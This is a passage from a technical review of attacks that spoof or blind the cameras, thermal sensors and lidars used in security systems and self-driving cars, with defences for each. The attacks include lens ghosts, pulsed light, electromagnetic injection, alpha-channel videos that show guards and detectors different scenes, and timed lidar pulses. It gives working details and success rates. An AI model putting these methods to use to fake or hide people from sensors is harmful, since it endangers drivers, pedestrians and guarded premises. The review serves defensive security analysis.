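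They recorded 120 images at each of three distances. At night, the detector Faster R-CNN reported a pedestrian in every image. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 also did so at 2 metres, but at 1 metre, where the ghost was larger, they reported one in only 76 and 61 per cent of images. Success rates by day were similar. When a small robot vehicle carried the camera slowly towards the source, the rates fell to 76 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 28 for YOLOv5 and 24 for YOLOv8. The confidence threshold for the two YOLO models was only 0.25, so a higher one might have rejected some of these ghosts. A fixed security camera resembles the stationary test, which was easier for the attacker.

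Combining the thermal camera with an ordinary one gave little protection. In simulations, two models that use both kinds of image classified the ghost as a pedestrian in up to 98.0 and 91.1 per cent of cases, although it did not appear in the ordinary images.

A false figure can also remain after the heat source has gone. Thermal cameras in vehicles regularly estimate the drift in their sensor and subtract it. If a hot shape stays in view during this correction, the camera keeps subtracting it afterwards, which leaves a dark figure in the image until a later correction, often after a few minutes. In tests at 40 km/h, the detectors reported these figures as pedestrians in at least 55.1 per cent of images from the most resistant of three cameras and at least 91.8 per cent from the most vulnerable. Fixed surveillance cameras more often correct themselves with an internal shutter, so this weakness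 may not affect them.

### Defences at the lens

A lens hood blocks light that arrives from outside the field of view. Man and colleagues object that a hood also narrows the view, which they consider unacceptable for many vehicles and surveillance systems. Bhupathiraju and colleagues think surveillance systems may be able to accept a narrower view, which seems the better judgement for a camera that watches one door or corridor. A hood does not stop light from a projector inside the field of view, but the bright source then appears in the recording, where a guard can notice it.

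*Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) notes that modern lenses with 20 or more elements would be unusable without anti-reflection coatings, but that ghosts still occur with hoods and coatings in place. Protective filters make ghosts more likely. The clear dome over a security camera could have a similar effect, since its two extra surfaces would raise the number of possible ghosts in the earlier 12-surface example from 66 to 91. Liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape, have fewer reflections, but few cameras used them when *GhostImage* appeared.

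Software can also look for ghosts in the image. This is difficult because ghosts are transparent and also occur naturally, and an attacker could compute a pattern that deceives the ghost detector too. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2023) reduces the task to checking whether a ghost overlaps a detected object, and uses consistency over space and time to remove false positives. The worst equal error rate was 5 per cent, meaning that the check missed 5 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine objects.

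This rate is low enough for a useful warning but too high for cancelling alarms automatically. If one in 10,000 detections were an attack and the 5 per cent rate applied to all the others, the check would flag about 500 genuine detections for every attack. The real number could be much lower, because many scenes contain no bright light that could cause a ghost.

Thermal cameras have a simpler remedy because a ghost's position is fixed relative to its source. Bhupathiraju and colleagues look for very hot areas and dim the pixels directly opposite. This removed every ghost in their test, and human bodies are too cool to trigger it. However, the method could also dim a real person standing opposite a hot exhaust pipe, and it cannot locate a source outside the picture.

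A second ordinary camera should work against the projector attack, because the beam has to be narrow to keep its detail. In the *GhostImage* tests, the beam was 5 centimetres wide at 1 metre and 25 centimetres at 5 metres. A camera a metre to one side would receive almost none of the light, and an attacker would need a second projector to deceive it.

Other checks examine the detected object instead of the lens. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the object moves as something of its class should. Muller and colleagues check for body parts, and report that an attacker who knows about this check needs changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on object trackers.

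Removing lens ghosts would not stop every attack of this kind, because an attacker can use a reflection instead. Man and colleagues also placed a pane of glass in front of a camera to combine a real sign with the reflection of a computed pattern, much as in the Ghost Attack on face recognition. This changed the classifier's output to the desired sign in 55 per cent of trials. However, the pane has to stand between the camera and the object.

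### Pulsed light and electromagnetic interference

Some newer attacks disturb how a camera assembles its image. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, directed pulsed light at eight cameras so that the exposures no longer matched. A Wyze security camera produced extremely dark images in 33.7 per cent of frames. The pulses triggered its low-visibility response in all ten trials, but continuous light and randomly timed flashes never did.

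This attack hides the scene rather than creating objects. An alert that the camera's view is obscured would therefore be correct, although it could still prompt a guard to investigate. The researchers' defence discards mismatched exposures before merging the rest. In their own image-processing software, it found all 756 corrupted exposures and rejected no clean ones, but they did not test it inside a commercial camera.

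Electromagnetic interference can disrupt a camera without light, because the camera's wiring can pick up radio signals like an antenna. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues produced controlled glitches in eight off-the-shelf camera systems. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created rainbow-like colours that led object detectors to make serious errors.

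Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closer to producing a false human figure in *GhostShot*. They report that they can inject any greyscale or coloured image, which in principle could include a picture of a person, into a camera with a CCD sensor in normal light. CCD sensors remain important in professional and scientific cameras, but CMOS sensors are now much more common, so the result may not apply to most security cameras.

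Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, propose a defence that uses pixels already present in many CMOS sensors. The manufacturer covers these pixels so that the camera can measure its own noise in darkness. Interference changes their values, whereas a change in the scene does not. If an attack alters r rows of the image,

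chance of escaping detection = (chance that one row looks normal)ʳ

If each row has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, an attack on 50 rows would escape about 0.5 per cent of the time. This assumes that the rows are independent, which may not be true for a steady radio signal. The best equal error rate in the experiments was 2.7 per cent, with the antenna only 5 to 20 centimetres from the equipment. The method would not detect a lens ghost, because the projector's light never reaches the covered pixels.

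## Augmented-reality images and altered video feeds

Electromagnetic interference can change a picture inside the camera, after the light has passed through the lens. Software can add a virtual person later, while the video travels from the camera to a detector or a guard's screen, and this false figure can trigger an alarm. The term "augmented reality" covers such composite video, images in a headset and images projected onto real surfaces, but each kind reaches different cameras and people.

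### One virtual intruder, shown in three ways

Suppose somebody wants a life-size figure to appear 10 metres from a security camera in an office corridor.

If the figure is in a headset, the security camera records only the wearer, perhaps looking at an empty stretch of floor.

If a projector puts the figure on the corridor wall, the camera records it, but the figure is flat and fades in bright light.

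Software that alters the video has none of these limits. It calculates each new pixel as

new pixel = α × figure + (1 − α) × original video

where α is the figure's opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). With the 4-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels of the earlier example, a person 1.8 metres tall fills 240 rows at 10 metres and 480 rows at 5 metres. The software can enlarge the figure as it "approaches", hide its legs behind a desk and darken the floor to imitate a shadow.

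| Who or what is looking | Headset image | Projection on the wall | Figure added to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard in the corridor, wearing the headset | A figure | A figure | An empty corridor |
| Guard in the corridor, without a headset | An empty corridor | A figure | An empty corridor |
| Guard watching the security video | An empty corridor | A figure | A figure |
| Detector reading the security video | Nothing to report | May report a person | May report a person |

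An altered video feed can fool the detector only if the attacker changes the video before the detector processes it. If the detector runs inside the camera and the attacker alters the video afterwards on the network, the guard's screen shows a figure but the detector raises no alarm. A second camera's video of the same area shows no figure unless the attacker alters it too.

### What a headset's own detector receives

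An app can run a detector on images from a headset's cameras, but a virtual intruder can fool the detector only if those images include virtual content. Meta's *Passthrough Camera API Overview* describes a feed from the forward-facing cameras of the Quest 3 headset, intended for computer vision, and distinguishes it from a feed that shows what the wearer sees, including virtual content. Apple's *Building spatial experiences for business apps with enterprise APIs for visionOS* likewise lists separate permissions for the main camera of the Vision Pro and for a composite of the physical world and digital content. A detector run on either combined feed might well report the intruder as a person.

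General-purpose AI models have often failed to identify the virtual objects in such composites as virtual. Duan, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes*, tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 298 composites. When the prompt asked only what was happening in the image, GPT-4o's answers mentioned virtual content for 71.4 per cent of the easy images but only 11.4 per cent of the 79 hard ones, where the virtual objects had realistic sizes and shadows. Asking directly about virtual content raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall rate from 61.4 to 93.3 per cent, but a security system that asks whether anyone is in the corridor does not give the model that hint. The objects included toys, food and shoes, and all three models date from 2024, so the rates for people and for current models could be quite different.

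A headset can also compare the camera image with the composite. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a system that does this to find virtual content that changes the meaning of a scene, such as an overlay that turns "Exit 3" into "Exit 8". It was right 88.94 per cent of the time on 452 pairs of videos but took about 7 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk 10 metres. A simpler comparison should be enough to detect a virtual intruder, because a person who appears in the composite but not in the camera image is virtual. However, the Quest 3 camera feed covers a smaller area than the wearer sees, so a real person near the edge could also be missing from it.

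The task is harder without the camera feed. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models only the composite, using 312 videos from a Quest 3. They tested whether the models noticed virtual items that contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "turn right", and found reasonable performance with room for improvement. A lone virtual person or object contradicts no other virtual item, so even a model with a perfect score on this test might accept it as real.

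The camera feed can contain false people too. For their 2025 student project at the University of Washington, *Augmented Reality Object Detection and Labeling*, Reinholdtsen and Stanciu ran the detector YOLOv8 on video from a home-made headset. The headset's lens reflects a phone screen into the wearer's eyes, and the phone's front camera films the surroundings. That camera occasionally recorded reflections off the lens, and the system then reported the wearer as a person in the scene. The students give no rate for this error and suggest using an external camera instead. Comparing the camera feed with the composite would not have exposed the error, because the reflection was real light, much like a Pepper's ghost, rather than a virtual image.

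A person wearing a headset can also raise a false alarm. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of deceptive virtual content on 26 people wearing a Vision Pro, and each kind changed the behaviour of 85 to 100 per cent of them. Most participants (88 per cent) walked around virtual obstacles that they recognised as not physical, and none suspected an attack. The study did not include a virtual person, but a guard wearing a headset might report one as real. The attacker would first have to compromise an app on the headset, and the guard could check by taking the headset off.

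### Virtual obstacles in live sensor data

Engineers add virtual people to live video to test how a car reacts to a pedestrian without endangering anyone. The results are also evidence of how recognition models respond to such figures.

In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) drew virtual pedestrians and objects into the camera images of a small electric car as it drove around a test track. The software added shadows and used depth measurements to hide any part of a figure that was behind a real object. One of the two driving systems they tested used ready-made recognition models with no extra training. It avoided a collision in 87.5 per cent of the runs in which a virtual pedestrian crossed the road in plain view. This rate overstates how reliably the system recognised the pedestrian, because it also sometimes braked for obstacles that were in neither the real scene nor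 the virtual one.

In a more convincing, direct comparison, the researchers placed a real obstacle in front of the car and then replaced it with a virtual copy. The car stopped without a collision in both cases, and its stopping positions differed by an average of 1.09 metres. The outlines that a recognition model drew around the real and virtual obstacles overlapped by 84 per cent.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, added virtual obstacles to depth data as well as to camera images. At each point in the depth image, the software kept the closer of the real and virtual surfaces. They tested two driving systems with a model car on indoor tracks, one relying on the camera and the other on a depth sensor. The table shows how often the car hit an obstacle or left its lane on the harder of two courses.

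| Driving system | Real obstacles | Virtual obstacles in real sensor data | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Depth sensor | 4 of 8 runs | 4 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 runs |

The car responded to the virtual obstacles much as it did to real ones, but the full simulation gave the opposite result for the camera system. The samples are small, and five runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Still, the experiment shows that a depth sensor offers no protection if an attacker can alter its data along with the video.

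An attacker would first have to break into the computers that process the sensor data, which these researchers already controlled. Apart from that, a wall-mounted security camera would be an easier target than a car because its view doesn't move. Shen and colleagues had to track the car's exact position to keep each figure in place.

### One video file, two scenes

If an attacker draws an intruder into a video, a guard who watches it sees the intruder too. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, describe a way to give the guard and the detector different scenes from the same file. It uses the alpha channel, which some video formats include to store the opacity α of each pixel. A video player normally shows

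displayed pixel = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour

Many players use a black background, which has a value of 0, so the displayed pixel is simply α × stored colour. Most detectors accept only red, green and blue values, so the software that prepares the video discards α and passes on the stored colour. The attacker therefore stores the scene meant for the detector as the colours and chooses

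α = brightness meant for the viewer / brightness meant for the detector

For example, if a pixel should have a brightness of 0.2 for the viewer and 0.7 for the detector, α is about 0.29. The player shows 0.29 × 0.7 ≈ 0.2, while the detector receives 0.7. In the corridor, the guard could be watching an empty floor while the detector processes a video of somebody walking along it.

Because α cannot exceed 1, the viewer's scene must be darker than the detector's at every pixel. Yi and colleagues limit the viewer's scene to the lowest 40 per cent of the brightness range. The method also works only in greyscale. They say the attack leaves no perceptible artefacts, but they report no test with viewers. A guard used to a bright colour picture would probably notice if it became dim and grey. Such a picture would be less suspicious at night, when many security cameras switch to black and white.

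The result also depends on the player's background colour. Against mid-grey (0.5), the pixel in the example would appear at about 0.56 instead of 0.2, and traces of the hidden scene would show through. According to Yi and colleagues, the YouTube and Google Drive players use grey.

The paper reports a success rate of 100 per cent, but this means only that the detected boxes always overlapped best with the labelled objects in the hidden video, out of 21 candidate videos. The researchers combined ten pairs of street videos and ran five detectors on the combined videos (three versions of YOLO, plus RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). The average overlap was 44 per cent with the hidden video and 8 per cent with the video meant for people. The score does not measure whether the detector gave each object the right class. The paper also gives no score for the hidden videos before they were altered, so it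 is unclear how much the loss of colour and contrast reduced the number of detections.

The results for Open-VCLIP, which matches videos to descriptions of actions, are easier to interpret. Across 6,660 altered videos, its first choice was the hidden action in 71.56 per cent of cases and the visible one in 0.06 per cent. The researchers' claim of 100 per cent success "across all scenarios" therefore does not fit their own data. They also show three examples in which Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden scene. The weakness is still real, because a model that never receives α has no access to the scene the guard is watching.

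*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025), the still-image study that inspired the video attack, found that 98 of the 100 image recognition systems it examined also discarded the alpha channel.

Ordinary security footage is a poor target because common formats such as MP4 have no alpha channel. The attack is better suited to a system that accepts uploaded files in other formats, where a hidden image of an intruder could trigger an alert but the guard would see nothing to explain it.

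Yi and colleagues suggest that the system either look for unusual patterns of transparency or blend each frame onto a black background before passing it to the detector. Blending is simple, and it gives the detector the same image that a player with a black background shows. To cover other players, the system could save the blended frames and show those to the guard.

### Signed video and authenticated cameras

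Blending removes hidden scenes, but it does not reveal whether somebody has drawn a figure into the visible picture. A digital signature can. The camera first computes a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the video changes. It then signs the hash with a private key stored inside the camera:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of frames + time + previous hash)

The receiver computes the hash again and uses the camera's public key to check that it matches the signature. If someone has added an image of an intruder to the video in transit, the check fails. Including the previous hash lets the receiver detect missing or reordered frames, and including the time lets it detect old footage replayed as live. The receiver has to check the signature before converting or compressing the video, because those steps change the hash.

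The recorder must also verify that the public key belongs to the right camera, so the installer gives each camera a certificate, and the recorder rejects video from any device without one. An attacker who plugs a laptop into the camera's cable then cannot simply send their own video. But if the attacker has taken over the camera's software, the camera may sign altered frames as well as real ones.

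Face recognition on phones has a similar problem, because software can imitate the phone's camera and supply a prepared video. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only fakes shown to the sensor, while a 2024 European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers how to test defences against injected biometric data.

None of these measures helps against a fake in front of the lens. A signature proves that a particular camera produced certain pixels at a certain time, even if the camera recorded a projection, a poster or a reflection in glass. The same applies to a lens ghost, and to electromagnetic interference that alters the image before the camera signs it. If someone projected an intruder onto the corridor wall, the camera's video would pass every check because it would come from the right camera, carry the right time and have no missing frames.

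## False objects matched across camera and lidar

Although a camera can correctly sign its video of a projected intruder, a sensor that measures distance, such as lidar, can show that nobody is there. But researchers have put false objects into lidar data too. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan reported that false objects matched across camera and lidar data deceived a recognition model in 85.5 per cent of attempts. They simulated the outputs of both sensors and did not carry out the attack with hardware. In the physical tests described below, researchers created false objects of a chosen shape only on older lidars and did not deceive a camera at the same time.

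### How lidar exposes a picture

Lidar sends out short laser pulses and measures how long each one takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

The formula divides by 2 because the light travels to the object and back. Suppose a camera and a lidar are side by side, 2 metres above a level road, and the camera's detector reports a person 20 metres away. If the person is real, a pulse aimed at the chest, 1.2 metres above the ground, returns after 133 nanoseconds. If the figure is an image projected on the road, the pulse passes through where the chest would be, hits the road 50 metres away (20 × 2 / (2 − 1.2)), and returns after 333 nanoseconds.

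A lidar return from the road behind an apparent person is stronger evidence that no one is there than the missing radar echo in the case of the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian. Radar may fail to detect a real body, but a laser pulse cannot pass through one to reach the road behind it.

Lidar can also distinguish a person from a life-size figure on a wall 20 metres away, which two cameras would struggle to do. A body 30 centimetres deep changes the timing of the echoes by up to 2 nanoseconds. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar chip that can resolve differences of 1 centimetre. Older sensors such as the Velodyne VLP-16 give a much coarser picture. The VLP-16 spreads 16 rows of pulses over 30 degrees, so at 20 metres the rows are 70 centimetres apart and only two or three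 of them hit a standing adult.

A solid fake still passes a check that compares camera and lidar detections. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that a self-driving vehicle in their trial stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. A shop mannequin would probably also pass, since both sensors would detect a human shape.

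### False echoes, from 2015 to 2023

A basic lidar accepts any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives 1 nanosecond before the real echo, the measured point moves 15 centimetres closer. To draw a shape, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire in each direction and time every false pulse accordingly.

The first attack, in 2015, recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back, but this method could not create an object closer than the attacker. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere aimed timed pulses at a VLP-16 lidar. The false points alone did not create an obstacle in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, so the researchers computed arrangements of points that exploited weaknesses in its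 recognition model. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the reported success rate as 75 per cent. Two of the researchers, Mao and Cao, wrote in *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to ‘see’ nonexistent obstacles* that each sensor can serve as a check on the others but that no system is immune from attack.

The Michigan group could inject about 60 points, but a nearby car normally produces about 2,000. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 into the same model of lidar from up to 10 metres away and formed them into the shapes of a car and a person. With that many points, an attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the recognition model.

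### What newer lidars prevent

Sato and colleagues measured false points on seven lidars but could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Many newer sensors vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will leave. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pairs of pulses and accepts an echo only if its two pulses are the right interval apart. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make attacks harder.

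The table combines the laboratory measurements with later road tests at 60 km/h, in which the attackers' equipment tracked a car from up to 110 metres away.

| Lidar | Built-in protection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Neither | Laboratory | More than 6,000 false points in a chosen shape |
| Helios 5515 | Random timing | Laboratory | About 3,200 scattered false points |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | Laboratory | 113 false points |
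| VLP-32c | Neither | Road | A false wall of about 1,000 points, 20 to 30 metres ahead |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | Road | A real pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time, from 20 to 70 metres away |
| AT128 | Fingerprinting | Road | A real pedestrian hidden 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, but 50% at 20 to 30 metres |

The last figure is no evidence that the attack worked at close range, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack. The results at longer range are more convincing, especially beyond 50 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack.

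Newer lidars therefore resist attacks that create a chosen object much better than attacks that hide a real one. An attacker can hide a person by flooding the receiver with pulses, and the false points can land anywhere. In a stationary outdoor test, Sato and colleagues used an improved version of this method to hide a parked car from the fingerprinted XT32 in 98 per cent of cases.

Scattered points can still cause a false alarm if the detector is sensitive enough. In simulations with random timing, one detector accepted between 10 and 100 per cent of false vehicles, depending on the lidar scans used to train it. These simulations may also overstate how much random timing protects against false vehicles. Sato and colleagues measured a 5-nanosecond spread in the Helios's timing, which would scatter points by 0.75 metres according to the distance formula, but they simulated a scatter of 1.5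 metres. The simulated scatter for the other four sensors with random timing is also about twice what the formula gives.

In a separate test of the false wall, a small self-driving vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stopped in front of it and stayed there throughout the attack. The vehicle detected obstacles only with an older lidar, the VLP-32c, so the test does not show whether a camera would have prevented the stop.

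In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false lidar points to make a vehicle miscalculate its own position. Electromagnetic interference may also alter lidar data without a laser, according to a Zhejiang University abstract in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025).

### Stronger fingerprints

A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but eye-safety rules limit a lidar's total laser power. If the sensor divides the same energy among N pulses, its range falls to about 1/√N of the original, so splitting one pulse into four would halve the range.

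Nonaka and colleagues avoid extra pulses by also varying the relative strength of the two pulses in each pair. Their system accepts an echo only if

|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

where the ratio is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. A real object weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey.

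In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the check kept 73 per cent of the measurements correct under attack, compared with none when it was not used. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so they have not yet shown that the chip can do this live. They tested only a flooding attack that hides objects. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would return the correct interval and ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that stopping this would need another defence.

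Flooded lidar data is also difficult to repair. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the attack leaves nearly random points, with no structure that software could use to recover the scene. But a system can recognise such noise as a fault and slow the car or alert a guard.

### False points behind a real car

Sensor fusion combines camera and lidar data into one description of the scene. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added up to 200 false lidar points to street scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. When the points formed a car where the camera image showed none, three of the four fusion models they tested generally detected a car there less than 5 per cent of the time. The fourth was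 more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

The researchers then placed the false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight to it. A single camera cannot measure the car's distance, so its image is consistent with lidar points anywhere along that line. In one example, 20 false points behind a real car made a fusion model report the car in the wrong place, although the lidar data still contained 238 genuine points from the car.

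For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one arrangement of false points created a false object. This is a best case for the attacker, because the researchers tried many combinations of distance and number of points for each car. In a physical test with a VLP-16 lidar, they also moved a cluster of false points behind a real car, but the lidar and the attacking equipment were stationary.

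This method needs a real object in view, so it cannot create a false detection of a person in an empty corridor. A projected figure could in principle supply the missing camera image of a person.

### The 85.5 per cent result

Khan and Hasan's study examines the combination of a false picture with false lidar points, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, proposes the same combination. They describe a fusion system that calculates which camera pixel corresponds to each lidar point, adds that pixel's visual information to the point, and passes the combined points to a detector. If the false picture and the false points line up, the system treats them as two measurements of one object.

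The researchers added a false car or pedestrian to each of 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead, using a picture in the camera image and a matching cluster of points in the lidar data. They counted a success when the detector reported the right class at the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

| False object | Successes | Success rate | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
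| Car | 176 of 200 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The scores for pedestrians are less alarming than the paper suggests. The paper describes a strong peak around 0.7, but if every success scored above 0.5 and the average was 0.56, fewer than a third can have reached 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore have rejected most of the false pedestrians.

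More seriously, the study does not show how much the false camera image contributed. Its detector, PointPillars, uses only lidar in its standard form, and Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as a lidar-only model. Khan and Hasan say they used it within a fusion system, but they report no results for false points alone or false pictures alone. In one of their examples, the detector reports a false pedestrian after lidar points are added, with no mention of a false picture. If the points alone would have succeeded nearly as often, the 85.5 per cent success rate is weak evidence of the danger of matching false objects across two sensors.

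The false objects also came from a library of real cars and pedestrians in the KITTI training scenes, so it is unsurprising that a detector trained on KITTI recognised clean copies of them. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a convincing set of false data can pass through this system if somebody can produce it.

### How hard the alignment would be

The attacker would have to produce the camera image and the lidar points at the same time. A person 50 centimetres wide and 30 metres away covers about 1 degree of the lidar's horizontal view. A lidar that turns ten times a second sweeps across that person in about 0.26 milliseconds, so all the false pulses for one scan have to arrive within that time. The attacker also has to time each pulse to within a few nanoseconds for its point to appear at the right distance.

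Such accuracy is possible on an old lidar, the VLP-16. In the laboratory tests, false points varied by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape moved by about 35 centimetres between scans. Random timing would scatter the points by about a metre to tens of metres, which would destroy the outline of a person.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that laser attacks are hard to sustain against moving vehicles because they need precise aiming and continuous contact. The road tests at 60 km/h weaken that argument, since the equipment kept its laser on the car. But those tests required custom tracking equipment and a straight, flat road, and did not involve matching anything in a camera image.

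Fooling the camera may be even harder than fooling the lidar. Khan and Hasan imagine an infrared laser that projects the figure onto a surface such as the road. By the earlier formula for stretched drawings, a figure that appears 1 metre tall and 30 metres ahead of a camera mounted 1.5 metres up needs a drawing 60 metres long (30 × 1 / (1.5 − 1)). An infrared laser would also produce a single-coloured pattern, whereas the simulation used pictures of real objects. Shining light into the lens would avoid the need to project onto the road, but the lens ghosts in earlier experiments worked best within a few metres.

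Fooling both the camera and the lidar on a moving car looks very difficult if the lidar is a current model. A stationary camera and an older, stationary lidar would be much easier to fool, because the sensors don't move and a full-height figure can be projected onto a wall. The attacker would still have to replace the lidar's echoes from the wall with a person-shaped cluster in front of it.

### How fusion settles a disagreement

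*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, identifies the two errors that matter as a "miss", when the system overlooks a danger, and a "ghost", when it reacts to a danger that does not exist. A rule that reduces one type of error often increases the other.

The simplest rules are to react when either the camera or the lidar detects a person, or only when both do. A third rule is majority voting. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind a BMW driving system, gives an example in which the car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar detect a pedestrian.

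The figures below are illustrative. Suppose the camera misses 2 per cent of real people, the lidar 5 per cent and the radar 20 per cent. A projected picture deceives the camera 90 per cent of the time, false lidar points deceive the lidar 80 per cent of the time, and any sensor not under attack reports a false person 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the rules give these results:

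| Rule | Real people missed | Projected picture accepted | False lidar points accepted | Matched picture and points accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either camera or lidar | 0.1% | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Both camera and lidar | 6.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 72% |
| Two of camera, lidar and radar | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 72% |

Requiring both sensors to detect a person stops nearly all fakes that appear to only one sensor, but it misses 69 times as many real people as accepting a detection from either. It also lets an attacker hide someone by flooding the lidar, which causes a correct camera detection to be rejected. Majority voting recovers most of the missed people and adds few false alarms. None of these rules offers much protection against a fake whose camera image and lidar points match.

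Instead of counting votes, a system can weigh the evidence:

odds of a real person = prior odds × camera evidence × lidar evidence

Each sensor reading multiplies the odds that a person is there by the chance of that reading if someone is there, divided by its chance if nobody is. In the earlier example, the camera alone gave odds of 99 to 1. If a lidar that misses 5 per cent of people then detects nothing, the odds fall only to about 5 to 1 (99 × 0.05), and the car should still brake. But if the lidar measures the road behind the figure's chest, and this would happen with only one real person in 100,000, the odds fall to about 1 to 1,000. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, as assumed earlier, braking and not braking are then about equally bad on average.

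An attacker can forge this evidence too. CARLO, a defence for lidar detectors, rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false points placed behind a real car could make CARLO reject the car, with a success rate of more than 40 per cent at 50 metres. A matched attack is worse for a system that combines evidence, because each false reading raises the system's confidence in the other.

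Calculations of how rarely fused systems fail often assume that the sensors fail independently. In Werling and colleagues' example, the three sensors miss none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. From these counts they estimate miss rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and the chance that at least two sensors miss the same person is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Slides from Mobileye make the same assumption for a scheme in which one system checks another's answer and switches to a third if the check fails. If each system fails with probability ε, the combined error is proportional to ε². A coordinated attack breaks this assumption because one cause affects several sensors at once. If such an attack deceived two of the three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, it would cause about nine times as many errors as the formula predicts from chance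 failures.

The same trade-off applies in buildings, where the second sensor is more often a motion or thermal detector than a lidar.

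## Intruder alarms and what a projected figure must get past

In a locked office building at night, a figure projected onto the end wall of a corridor must get past several checks before anybody responds. An object detector has to classify the figure as a person, and a tracker has to follow it long enough to satisfy the alarm rule. The figure may then have to trigger a heat or motion sensor as well, and an operator has to believe that the video shows a real person.

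No published test appears to have set off a commercial intruder alarm with a projection, a hologram or a picture on a screen. *PhantomMotion* (He, Huang and Fang, 2026) came closest, triggering 15 security cameras and three alarm systems, but it used heat from a laser instead of a picture. Evidence of real incidents is weaker. In a repair forum post, *How can I stop Hologram images*, Brinkley complained that people trying to break into a workshop were putting holograms in front of its security cameras. The complaint is unconfirmed and does not mention an alarm going off.

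The evidence for each step therefore comes from separate experiments, many of them on cars. The most useful evidence for the first step comes from the 2023 road tests by Man and colleagues, who showed ordinary pictures of people on the back of a truck and filmed them from a car behind. The detector YOLOv3 detected a person for at least three frames in a row in 63 per cent of attempts with a television screen and 59 per cent with a projector. The projected picture shook and went out of focus as the vehicles moved. A picture on a corridor wall would stay steady and in focus, so a detector would probably find it more often, although newer detectors may respond differently from YOLOv3.

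### Accidental triggers

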